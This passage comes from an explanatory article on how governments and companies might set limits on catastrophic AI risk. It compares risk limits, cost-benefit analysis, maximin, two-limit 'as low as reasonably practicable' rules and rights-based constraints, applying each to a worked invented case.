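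They also consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can check with tests. A company might estimate how much help with making a pathogen would push the risk of an attack above the limit, then require extra safeguards for any model that gives that much help.

Later work has tried to make the limits more precise. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected size of the harm, so a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. Many regulators, however, have separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. The paper also proposes a risk budget, with an acceptable limit for each component of an AI system. A budget would show which component needed attention, but somebody would still have to choose the total.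 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that existing work on catastrophic AI risk typically discusses uncertainty through stories and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. Numerical limits will be of little use until researchers estimate those probabilities.

### The same case under each criterion

Barnett and Scher lean towards cost-effectiveness analysis, which works much like a risk limit when the goal is a set level of risk. If the goal is a yearly risk of no more than 0.5 per cent, officials would monitor if the risks matched the estimates and prohibit if they were three times as high.

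| Criterion | At the estimated risks | If every risk triples |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Monitor | Prohibit |
| Strict maximin | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | Prohibit | Prohibit |
| Risk limit of 0.1% | Prohibit | No option passes |
| Cheapest way to reach 0.5% or less | Monitor | Prohibit |
| A right that rules out this monitoring | Prohibit, or do nothing if a ban needs the same monitoring | Prohibit, or do nothing if a ban needs the same monitoring |

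The goal of 0.5 per cent leads to the same choices as cost-benefit analysis only because 0.5 happens to suit this case. With a goal of 0.1 per cent, officials would prohibit the AI at the estimated risks and give up 39 of expected value.

In the last row, officials rule out any option that would violate the right, then choose the one with the highest expected value from those left. Enforcing a ban usually requires monitoring, so the right may rule out a ban too. People would then be free from surveillance but exposed to the full risk.

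### Rules that combine criteria

A government can reject every option that exceeds a risk limit, then choose the remaining option with the highest net benefit. This protects people from a large risk that would pass a cost-benefit test only because the gains were also large. Officials have to set the limit and decide what to do if no option meets it. The natural fallback is the option with the lowest risk, which in the invented case is prohibition.

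Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the upper one, a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, companies must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the upper limit is 0.8 per cent and the lower one is 0.05 per cent. Doing nothing is unacceptable, and monitoring falls between the limits. Moving from monitoring to prohibition would sacrifice 79 to avoid an expected loss of 40, so on cost-benefit grounds officials should stop at monitoring. Under the two-limit rule, the decision depends on whether a cost of about twice the benefit is grossly disproportionate. If officials set the bar at three times the benefit, they must prohibit the AI. They could remove much of the vagueness that critics see in this standard by publishing the multiple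 they use.

Sunstein describes another combination, based on experiments in which people chose a principle for distributing goods and services. Most preferred to maximise the average, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Applied to AI, this would mean pursuing the largest net benefit while guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of safety. People would still have to agree on the minimum, and no government could guarantee it against a danger that might kill everyone.

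A risk limit can also prompt a decision without dictating it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This works well when risk estimates are poor, because a false alarm delays a product by a few weeks instead of ending it. But a regulator could only watch unless it had the power to stop the model, and even then it would need a way to decide when to use that power.

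A government can rule out certain intrusions and use cost-benefit analysis for everything else. Judges and legislators would have to decide which rights are absolute and which give way in an emergency. A ban on reading private messages without a warrant is easier to apply than a general right to privacy, which almost any register could infringe to some degree.

Each of these rules requires somebody to choose a number or a boundary that the analysis cannot supply. Koessler and colleagues think regulators can set risk limits most legitimately, but they also encourage companies to experiment with such limits. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they train or release a powerful model, so if no regulator sets a limit, companies will keep choosing the level of risk for everyone else.
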